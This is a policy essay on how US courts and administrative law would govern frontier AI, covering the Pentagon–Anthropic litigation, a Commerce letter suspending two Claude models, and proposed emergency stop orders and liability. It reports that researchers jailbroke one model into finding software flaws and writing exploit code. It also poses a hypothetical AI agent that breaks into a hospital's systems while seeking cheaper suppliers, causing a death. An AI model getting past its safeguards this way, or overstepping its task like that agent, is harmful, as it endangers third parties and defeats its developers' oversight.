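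*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) took a similar approach to environmental reviews. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah after a review of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the review needed more analysis of the oil drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, again without dissent, and told judges to respect an agency's reasonable choices about the scope and detail of such reviews.

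The two-test rule should survive judicial review if the regulator admits how unreliable the tests are and explains why a second would catch failures that the first misses. But the statute has to permit action on incomplete evidence. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a strict workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, because the agency had not first found a "significant risk" at existing levels. The Clean Air Act, by contrast, lets regulators act on pollution that they may reasonably expect to endanger health. An AI statute with similar wording would let its regulator act without waiting for a catastrophe to prove the risk.

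### What the statute means

For 40 years, courts also deferred to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes. Under *Chevron* (1984), a judge accepted an agency's reasonable reading even if the judge preferred another. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) recounts that Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during the *Chevron* deliberations that he went with the agency when he got confused.

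In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, but they do not have to accept it. The case concerned a government rule that made herring boats carry observers and pay for them, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The statute allowed observers but did not say whether these boats had to pay.

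Several AI proposals would put examiners inside companies, and their drafters should say who pays for them to avoid disputes over what the law requires. The FRONTIER Act's conflicting instructions on its computing thresholds could cause similar disputes. Before *Loper Bright*, an official who lowered a threshold to keep up with more efficient training could have asked the court to defer to the official's reading of the Act. Now a judge would settle the conflict, and the Act's express power to raise thresholds would count against an official who lowered one.

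Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still keep a law flexible by expressly telling an agency to define a term. The court then checks only that the definition stays within the limits Congress set and that the agency reasoned properly. For example, Congress could let the regulator define a "substantial modification" of a model, a phrase whose meaning will change with the technology.

The power to stop a model needs much more explicit wording because of the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected the EPA's plan to shift electricity generation away from coal, which was based on an old and rarely used provision of the Clean Air Act. The Court required clear authorization from Congress for decisions of such economic and political importance. An AI statute that told a regulator to "reduce catastrophic risk" might therefore not let it halt a training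 run, but one that listed that power and the conditions for using it probably would. The doctrine is a greater threat to any agency that tries to block models under an older, general law.

### Fines and juries

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases, and in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court applied it to fines that agencies had long imposed themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission had tried the hedge-fund manager George Jarkesy for fraud before its own judge and fined him and his firm $300,000. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had a right to a jury because the charge closely resembled the common-law claim of fraud and the fine was a punishment.

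The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which had allowed fines without a jury for breaches of workplace-safety rules that had no common-law equivalent. The FRONTIER Act's fines for missing a filing deadline or refusing an examiner access resemble the fines in that case, but its fines for misrepresenting what the company has done resemble penalties for fraud, a common-law claim.

Lower courts have struggled to decide when an agency can impose a penalty without a jury trial. In July 2025 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia allowed the Federal Aviation Administration to fine a company over a hazardous paint shipment without a jury. The same court stopped the Labor Department from penalizing a farm in the department's own proceedings for breaking promises to its workers, because the case resembled an ordinary contract claim. That year other appeals courts considered fines on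 telephone companies for mishandling customers' location data. The companies could have refused to pay and waited for the government to sue them before a jury, and the courts split over whether that option satisfied the right to a jury trial. The Supreme Court took up the question in January 2026.

An AI statute could avoid the dispute by sending contested fines to a federal court from the start. Fines would take longer to impose, but they are less urgent than an order to stop a model. A jury is well suited to deciding whether executives lied but poorly suited to judging whether a safeguard was technically adequate, so the statute should keep the technical decision separate from the fine.

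### Blocking a model as censorship

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech in advance, and American courts are more suspicious of it than of punishment after the speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A language model produces text, its developer chooses much of what it will and won't discuss, and its users have a right to receive information. A developer could therefore compare an agency that approves models to a board that licenses books.

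Some older cases about computer code support the comparison. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that requiring a mathematician to get an export licence before publishing encryption software was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision.

The government would reply that it is regulating what a product does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court applied a more lenient test because the order was aimed at the program's function. The Supreme Court also used a lenient test in 2025 when it upheld the law forcing the sale of TikTok. Judges have not settled whether a model's output is anyone's speech. In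 May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as speech.

This reply works best for a model that breaks into computers by itself. It works less well for one that explains how to grow a pathogen, because the danger there comes from what the words communicate. Publishing a model's weights also looks more like publishing a book than running a service does. Congress could improve the government's chances by basing any block on measured abilities and never on opinions. It could also require the regulator to go to court quickly and prove its case there, as *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) requires of film censors.

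Reporting duties raise a smaller First Amendment problem. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handle hate speech and misinformation, because those parts forced the companies to speak on controversial subjects. A rule that requires a developer to report test results and security measures is legally safer than one that requires it to report its views on political bias.

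### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has been in court with Anthropic since March 2026. The dispute is about military purchasing, but it has tested several of these doctrines in a case involving a frontier developer. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but the department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company publicly refused the day before.

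On the 27th, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He signed the formal determination on 3 March under two statutes. Challenges under one statute go to ordinary trial courts and challenges under the other go to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

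The government's main argument is that the military cannot depend on a supplier that may build its own restrictions into each new version of a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who cited Anthropic's refusal of the contract term and its ability to change a model's guardrails and weights. He added that an Anthropic executive had once questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier's control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who rely on the system.

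Government lawyers denied that they were punishing speech. They said the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately, and that it would hardly have kept negotiating if it objected to public criticism. They conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they also told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department.

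Anthropic replied that the department had accepted similar limits for two years and had given it a Top Secret clearance. The company said it could not see, alter or switch off a model once the military had deployed it, and that the department and its contractors tested each new version first. It had also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

| Issue | California trial court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
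|---|---|---|
| Legal definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Does Anthropic fit it? | No, the law targets covert acts | Yes, and its motive does not matter |
| No hearing beforehand | Violated due process | Lawful because of urgency, and any statutory error was harmless |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The refused contract term was the cause |
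| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the government, by two votes to one |

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the department had stated that milder measures were unavailable but had not discussed any. The department's own regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The day after the formal designation, Michael told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the department's stated reasons were a pretext.

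Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation vacated and to a permanent injunction against carrying out the directives. The department may still choose another supplier. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none.

In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation under the second statute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges gave more weight to the military's control over its AI supply during a war than to one company's financial losses. In September, the majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their finding that the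 department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the military considered necessary. They also accepted Hegseth's decision to make a clean break rather than slowly review every use of Claude.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage," so she thought "manipulate" covered only deliberately deceptive acts. In her view, the law does not apply to a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

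The rulings conflict partly because the statutes differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. After *Loper Bright*, a drafter should expect small differences in statutory wording to decide a case. But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted, which the wording does not explain.

The ruling on harmless error may matter more for future AI regulation. The majority reasoned that Anthropic lost nothing by not getting an early hearing, because it answered the evidence later and Hegseth still refused to reconsider. That gives agencies little reason to listen first, since officials seldom reverse a decision they have announced. The opposite rule would cause problems in a real emergency, when an official may have to act before hearing the company.

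On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the company (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case. The designation under the second statute stands until the court rules otherwise.

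### Does review improve rules or delay them?

Anthropic won a preliminary injunction in California 17 days after it sued. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months to decide, even on an expedited schedule. Rules can take far longer, partly because agencies prepare for lawsuits before anyone files one. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the federal workplace-safety agency took more than seven years on average to issue a significant standard, which officials and experts attributed partly to the demands of judicial review. In a recent example from Caputo, the Environmental Protection Agency spent three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation to change one number, the limit for fine particles.

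Fear of losing in court can also push an agency towards weaker tools. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that the highway safety agency largely gave up on ambitious rules after courts rejected some of its early standards. It turned to recalls, which were easier to defend in court but did less for safety.

Other studies found less delay. Jason and Susan Yackee (2010, 2012) examined decades of federal rulemaking and found little sign that procedure had generally stopped agencies from issuing rules in reasonable time. William Jordan (2000) followed rules that the D.C. Circuit had sent back between 1985 and 1995 and found that most of the agencies still achieved their main goals. Richard Pierce objected that the Yackees counted many minor rules, while the delays affect the important and contested ones. His objection matters for frontier AI because nearly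 every rule would be important and contested by companies that can afford good lawyers.

There is also evidence that court review changes agencies' decisions. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott reported in 1990 that when courts sent a decision back, the challengers won major changes from the agency about 40% of the time. That doesn't prove the new decisions were better. *State Farm* is more persuasive evidence that review can improve decisions. After losing that case, the highway agency issued a new rule in 1984 that led to airbags in most cars. It later estimated that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017, although some of those cars would probably have had airbags without the rule.

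Judicial review seems worth keeping for AI rules, but a regulator that must answer every possible objection before acting would fall behind the technology. Congress could let the regulator issue interim rules that take effect immediately and expire after a year unless it has justified them.

### Judges and technical evidence

Most federal judges are generalists, and Congress has sometimes responded by creating specialist courts. The Tax Court has 19 seats, and its judges serve 15-year terms. The Federal Circuit, created in 1982, hears nearly all patent appeals. It made patent law more uniform, but Matthew Henry and John Turner (2006) found that it was also much less willing than earlier appeals courts to uphold rulings that a patent was invalid. The Supreme Court later overturned some of its doctrines, including one that gave patent holders a near-automatic right to an injunction against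 infringers.

An AI court would also have too few cases. The Tax Court receives tens of thousands a year, whereas a handful of frontier developers might bring only a few. Its judges would gain experience slowly, and the companies would have a strong interest in who was appointed. Sending every challenge to the D.C. Circuit would be simpler, since that court already reviews many agency decisions. The statute would have to send all related claims there, or companies and officials could face conflicting rulings, as in the Anthropic litigation.

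Federal rules also let judges appoint their own expert witnesses, but in a survey that the Federal Judicial Center published in 1993, only about one judge in five had ever done so. The best-known success came in lawsuits over silicone breast implants. A judge appointed four scientists in 1996, and two years later they reported no good evidence that implants caused the immune diseases in question. Their report helped resolve the litigation, but AI can change a lot in the two years it took them.

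In a challenge to an agency's decision, an expert can explain the record but should not add new evidence for or against the decision. The government's record in the California case contained almost nothing about how Claude works on military systems, so Lin consulted a declaration by an Anthropic executive for background, and the government also relied on part of it. A neutral technical adviser could have given her the same background without making her depend on one of the parties.

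Caputo suggests that judges use AI to search large records and find the assumptions behind an agency's conclusion. This could save time, but the court would have to check the results and avoid models made by a company in the case or by a competitor with an interest in the outcome.

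## Emergency orders to stop a model

On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about two models it had released three days earlier. Claude Fable 5 was on general sale. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. The letter's main demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was that Anthropic get a licence before exporting either model to any country or transferring it to any "foreign person."

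The demand also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Both were off by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

### What the letter relied on

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately notify one company that it needs an export licence. BIS has often sent such letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

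Lutnick cited a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never used the interim-control power before. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

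The stated reason was a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, but Lutnick gave no evidence for this in the letter. Officials told Anthropic verbally about a different concern, a "jailbreak," or way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had used one to make Fable find flaws in software.

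The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." He also said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, an account that *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts with the company's. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company's later account is a little less reassuring because it adds that Fable once wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models and found that all could do it.

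Anthropic named the models it tested, but the government published nothing. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk, and he named CAISI as the unit that makes such evaluations. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards can still fail against one technique. Without CAISI's findings, outsiders can't tell whether a worldwide shutdown was a reasonable response.

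### Why a court could do little

The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. A company therefore cannot make the usual argument that an official acted without good reasons, an argument that helped Anthropic against the Pentagon in California. It can still argue that the order violates the Constitution or that the official had no power to issue it. A federal appeals court left room for both claims in *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), which concerned a similar bar in an older export law. The claim that the official lacked power is hard to win because the Supreme Court, in *NRC v. Texas* (2025), limited it to cases in which an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and does something that a statute specifically prohibits.

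Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company argues in its complaint that the order exceeded the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

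Legion's best argument is that using a model is not an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt is a release. The user never sees the model's weights or source code, and BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In a 2016 rule, BIS also explained that potential access to technology is not a release.

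The government could reply that foreign laboratories copy models by "distillation," which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, that some answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build cyberweapons. That theory would more easily justify blocking those answers than blocking the whole model. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The letter's theory was therefore weak for ordinary users, though stronger for foreign employees who could handle the weights. It may still have been enough, because there was so little judicial review.

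### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, including their foreign employees, and also restored access for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable the next day.

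Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The withdrawal letter also relied on Anthropic's promises to report security risks and malicious use, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

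Anthropic also offered government testers early access, help from its staff and computing power for their research. Some of these promises may be good policy, but the government obtained them while it was keeping the company's best products off the market, and they bind only one developer. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the administration could have endangered the sale.

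### The voluntary order and ARI's claim

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed the executive order of 2 June on voluntary early access for the government. Kessler linked the two in his July testimony, saying companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that an "is informed" letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

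A process is hardly voluntary if the government can take a product off the market when its maker declines to join. Cooperation may not protect a company either. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. If that is right, Anthropic did roughly what the order calls for and still received the letter three days after launch.

The letter is also the best-documented evidence for ARI's claim that the administration regularly prevents frontier releases on unspecified criteria. The part about criteria is well supported, since Lutnick published none in June and the framework under the executive order was still secret in the autumn. It is harder to show that the administration regularly prevents releases. The government stopped Fable and Mythos after their release, which was closer to a recall. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6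 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios adds that OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable. These cases show that the administration could hold back models from two leading developers in one month, but they don't establish a regular practice. However, "is informed" letters are confidential, so the public might not learn of other cases.

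### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, what would get the controls lifted and who would decide. Jay Obernolte, one of the signers, introduced the FRONTIER Act about five weeks later. It would require the government to answer most of these questions whenever it stopped a model.

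Under section 8, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," meaning one that is "present or impending." The order could apply to certain users or uses, or only while a particular safeguard is missing. The secretary could therefore block a model's cybersecurity functions and leave the rest running. The procedure has four stages:

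- The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order lasts at most 45 days.
- The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The developer may see all the information behind the order, and the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
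- The secretary may then issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days and is renewable if the secretary makes a new finding based on current facts.
- The developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The judge may overturn an order that is unlawful or arbitrary, and either side can appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

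Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. The developer could ask the secretary to lift the order at any time, and the secretary would have to answer within 14 days. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days. The public would see final orders, with redactions, but the bill does not require the secretary to publish provisional ones.

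The obvious weakness is that a developer would have to wait for a judge. The secretary would choose the hearing officer, and no court could suspend a provisional order for ordinary legal errors. The exception is for claims that section 8 itself, or the secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. It doesn't clearly cover a developer that accepts the law but claims the secretary used it to punish the company for criticizing the government, although a court might read the exception broadly.

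Section 8 would also be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue immediately over an order that bypassed Section 8. But whether the clause applies depends on the government's reason for acting, and Lutnick's stated reason was diversion to foreign military intelligence. A later secretary could send the same letter and deny that catastrophic risk was a major reason for it. Congress could close this gap by barring the use of export controls to cut off ordinary users of a model that runs on its developer's servers.

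The bill's definition of catastrophic risk would also allow a dispute like the one over Fable. A model's help with a cyberweapon counts only if the help is "not publicly available," which would favour a developer whose competitors sell equally capable models. But the bill excludes public information only if people can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's main defence, that eight other models could write the same code, would have succeeded.

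### Two faster checks

Under ARI's plan, a few senior officials could, after consulting technical advisers, order a model stopped immediately. The order would expire after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it before then. It would stay in force while the court quickly considered the request, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. ARI does not say how long that period should be.

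The government would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. In American administrative law, the phrase usually means evidence that a reasonable person could accept as sufficient, so an official could meet the test without proving that harm was likely. The larger difference from section 8 is that the government would have to go to court within three days, whereas under the bill the developer would have to wait for a final order and then sue.

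Aviation has a comparable check. If the FAA suspends an airline's certificate in an emergency, the suspension takes effect at once. The airline then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether an emergency exists, and the board must answer within five days. It has 60 days to decide the full appeal. A similar board for AI could have technical staff, which a court lacks, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss its members.

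The FAA uses a different kind of order to ground a type of aircraft, and airlines challenge it in an appeals court. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day. On 24 January it approved instructions for inspecting and repairing them, and the first planes flew again two days later. The grounding lasted about as long as the Fable suspension. However, mechanics had a specific part to inspect and airlines knew what would return each plane to service, while Anthropic had to negotiate in June to find out what would end the suspension.

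A stop order also works only if the developer can carry it out, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain that ability. Anthropic needed only a few hours to cut off a model that ran on servers it or its partners controlled. Customers had more work to do, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to look for sales tools, coding software and automated agents that might still be sending requests to the models.

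Section 8 would let the government order a shutdown but would not require developers to prepare for one. Also requiring that preparation would matter most for AI agents that act on other companies' computers, where closing the main service may not stop work already under way. A section 8 order would not stop an outsider who had already downloaded a model's published weights, because it would bind outsiders only if they knew of the order and acted together with the developer.

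### One dispute under three systems

Imagine that government testers find a jailbreak that lets amateurs attack the control systems of water utilities. Officials stop the model on day 0 without warning, and the developer objects on day 1. On day 12 it offers a fix. On day 25 a neutral laboratory finishes comparing the model with its competitors and finds that they all give nearly the same help. The 14-day limit on the court in ARI's plan is also invented.

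| Day | A letter like Lutnick's | FRONTIER Act | ARI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model goes off, with no end date | Provisional order takes effect | Order takes effect |
| 1 | Developer starts negotiating and applies for a licence | Developer requests a hearing | Developer prepares for court |
| 3 | No deadline | Congress must have a copy of the order | Government must have asked a court for an extension |
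| 12 | Officials may consider the fix | Developer asks the secretary to lift the order | Developer shows the court its fix |
| 17 | No deadline | Secretary is still considering the fix | Court must have ruled, or the order ends |
| 26 | No deadline | Secretary must answer the request to lift the order | Any appeal continues |
| 31 | No deadline | Secretary must decide after the hearing | Any appeal continues |
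| 38 | No deadline | Order ends unless the secretary has made it final | Any appeal continues |
| 91 | Officials should have decided on the licence or referred it to the president | A final order issued on day 35 is still running | Any appeal continues |

Under the bill, the laboratory's comparison arrives in time for the hearing decision, but the department that issued the order makes that decision. If the secretary issues a final order on day 35, the developer can sue on day 36, and the court has until day 46 just to set a schedule. The order would expire on day 125 unless the secretary renewed it.

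ARI's plan gets the developer a court ruling much sooner, but the judge has to rule eight days before the comparison is ready, and might let a dangerous model be released or keep a harmless one off the market. A better rule would let the judge extend the order for a few days if the government could name a test in progress and say when it would finish. With a letter like Lutnick's, the comparison might never matter, because no one has to consider it by a set date.

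### The cost of a wrong decision

How easily officials should be able to stop a model depends partly on the cost of stopping it unnecessarily and the cost of failing to stop it when needed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a stop costs $20 million a day in lost sales and disruption and would prevent an attack causing $1 billion in damage. A one-day stop is worth its cost if the chance of an attack that day is at least 2%, since 2% of $1 billion is $20 million. If the stop would work only half the time, perhaps because attackers can switch to another model, the chance must be at least 4%.

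A 2% daily risk is very high. Over 45 days, it would amount to about a 60% chance of at least one attack. Damage of $1 billion is also the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe, so stopping a model over the risk of the smallest catastrophe the bill covers would need a strong case. The break-even risk is similar for the bill's other threshold, 50 deaths. The Transportation Department valued a prevented death at $13.7 million in 2024, which makes 50 deaths equivalent to $685 million and the break-even risk about 3% a day.

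The conclusion reverses for much larger disasters. If a model might help cause a pandemic costing $1 trillion, stopping it would be worth $20 million a day even if the daily chance of that were one in 50,000. Nobody can measure a chance that small, and an official could use the same reasoning to keep almost any capable model off the market indefinitely. The law therefore has to require some evidence of a specific danger, however large the possible loss.

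A stop can also increase risk. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the June controls, and some researchers complained that the ban interfered with legitimate security work. The $20 million should include the damage from attacks that defenders fail to prevent without the model, but that damage would be hard to estimate in the first few days.

Section 8 sets the maximum fine for disobeying at $10 million a day for each violation. A developer that would lose $20 million a day by obeying might find it cheaper to pay a single fine, so the threat of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations would probably do more to make developers comply.

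The burden of proof affects how often officials stop a model needlessly and how often they fail to prevent an attack. Suppose officials receive 100 warnings of an attack, of which 10 are real. With a light burden, they stop the model in nine of the real cases and 45 of the false ones. With a heavy burden, they stop it in six real cases and nine false ones. Each stop costs $20 million a day, each missed attack costs $1 billion, and every stop in a real case prevents the attack.

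| Burden on the government | Models stopped | Attacks missed | Total cost if stops last 3 days | Total cost if stops last 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 54 | 1 | $4.2 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Heavy | 15 | 4 | $4.9 billion | $7.0 billion |

With these numbers, the light burden is cheaper than the heavy one only for stops of less than about four days. If each attack would cost more than $2.6 billion, the light burden is cheaper even for ten-day stops. The exact figures mean little, but the pattern supports letting officials act on weak evidence at first and requiring stronger evidence as the stop continues.

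Section 8 would require the secretary to issue written findings for a final order, but they might come more than five weeks after the model was shut off. ARI's deadline is much closer to the four-day mark in the example. ARI's court would still need to apply a stricter test at each extension, because a three-day stop is seldom long enough to fix anything. Even with daily meetings and the government's help, Anthropic took more than two weeks to bring Fable back online.

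## Liability and insurance as regulation

A developer that expects to pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to prevent that harm, even if no official ever examines the developer. Tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever wronged them for compensation, can therefore work as a kind of regulation.

In an ordinary tort case, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would, that the breach caused the harm, and that the plaintiff suffered a loss for which a court can award damages. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach and was a foreseeable kind of result.

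Liability affects behaviour before any harm occurs, when the company decides how careful to be. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $300 million in harm, and the victims would win their lawsuits half the time. The expected harm is $3 million, but the company expects to pay only $1.5 million. It would spend $1 million on a safeguard that removes the risk, but not $2 million, even though that is less than the expected harm.

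Judge Learned Hand gave the classic test for breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Omitting a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. A developer that omitted the $2 million safeguard would be negligent under this test but would still profit, because half the victims' claims fail.

### Three claims over one accident

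Suppose a retailer tells an AI agent to find cheaper suppliers. The agent breaks into a hospital's computers, patient records go offline, and a patient dies. The family could sue the agent's developer under at least three legal theories.

| Claim | What the family must prove, besides causation | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer omitted a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken | Nobody knew how to prevent this behaviour |
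| Product liability | The agent is a product with a defective design or inadequate warnings | The agent is a service |
| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | The activity is uncommon and very risky even with reasonable care | Millions of people use agents safely |

Lawyers usually combine theories of liability. The complaint in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) includes negligence and strict product liability for both design and warnings. Even under strict product liability, many courts expect the plaintiff to show that a safer design was feasible. Product liability may also not apply to AI systems at all. Courts have typically treated software as a service rather than a product, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply product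 liability law to AI systems, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports.

Under the third theory, strict liability, the family would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, whose owner is liable for a bite however good the cage was. Strict liability also affects how much of the activity a company undertakes. A developer that is liable only for negligence pays nothing once it has taken reasonable care, so liability gives it no reason to run fewer agents. A strictly liable developer also pays for accidents that reasonable care does not prevent, and might decide that some uses are not worth the expense. The comparison with dynamite fits the training of an unreleased frontier model better than it fits a chatbot that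 hundreds of millions of people use.

### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell (1984) bases the choice between liability and regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued, and how much each system costs to run.

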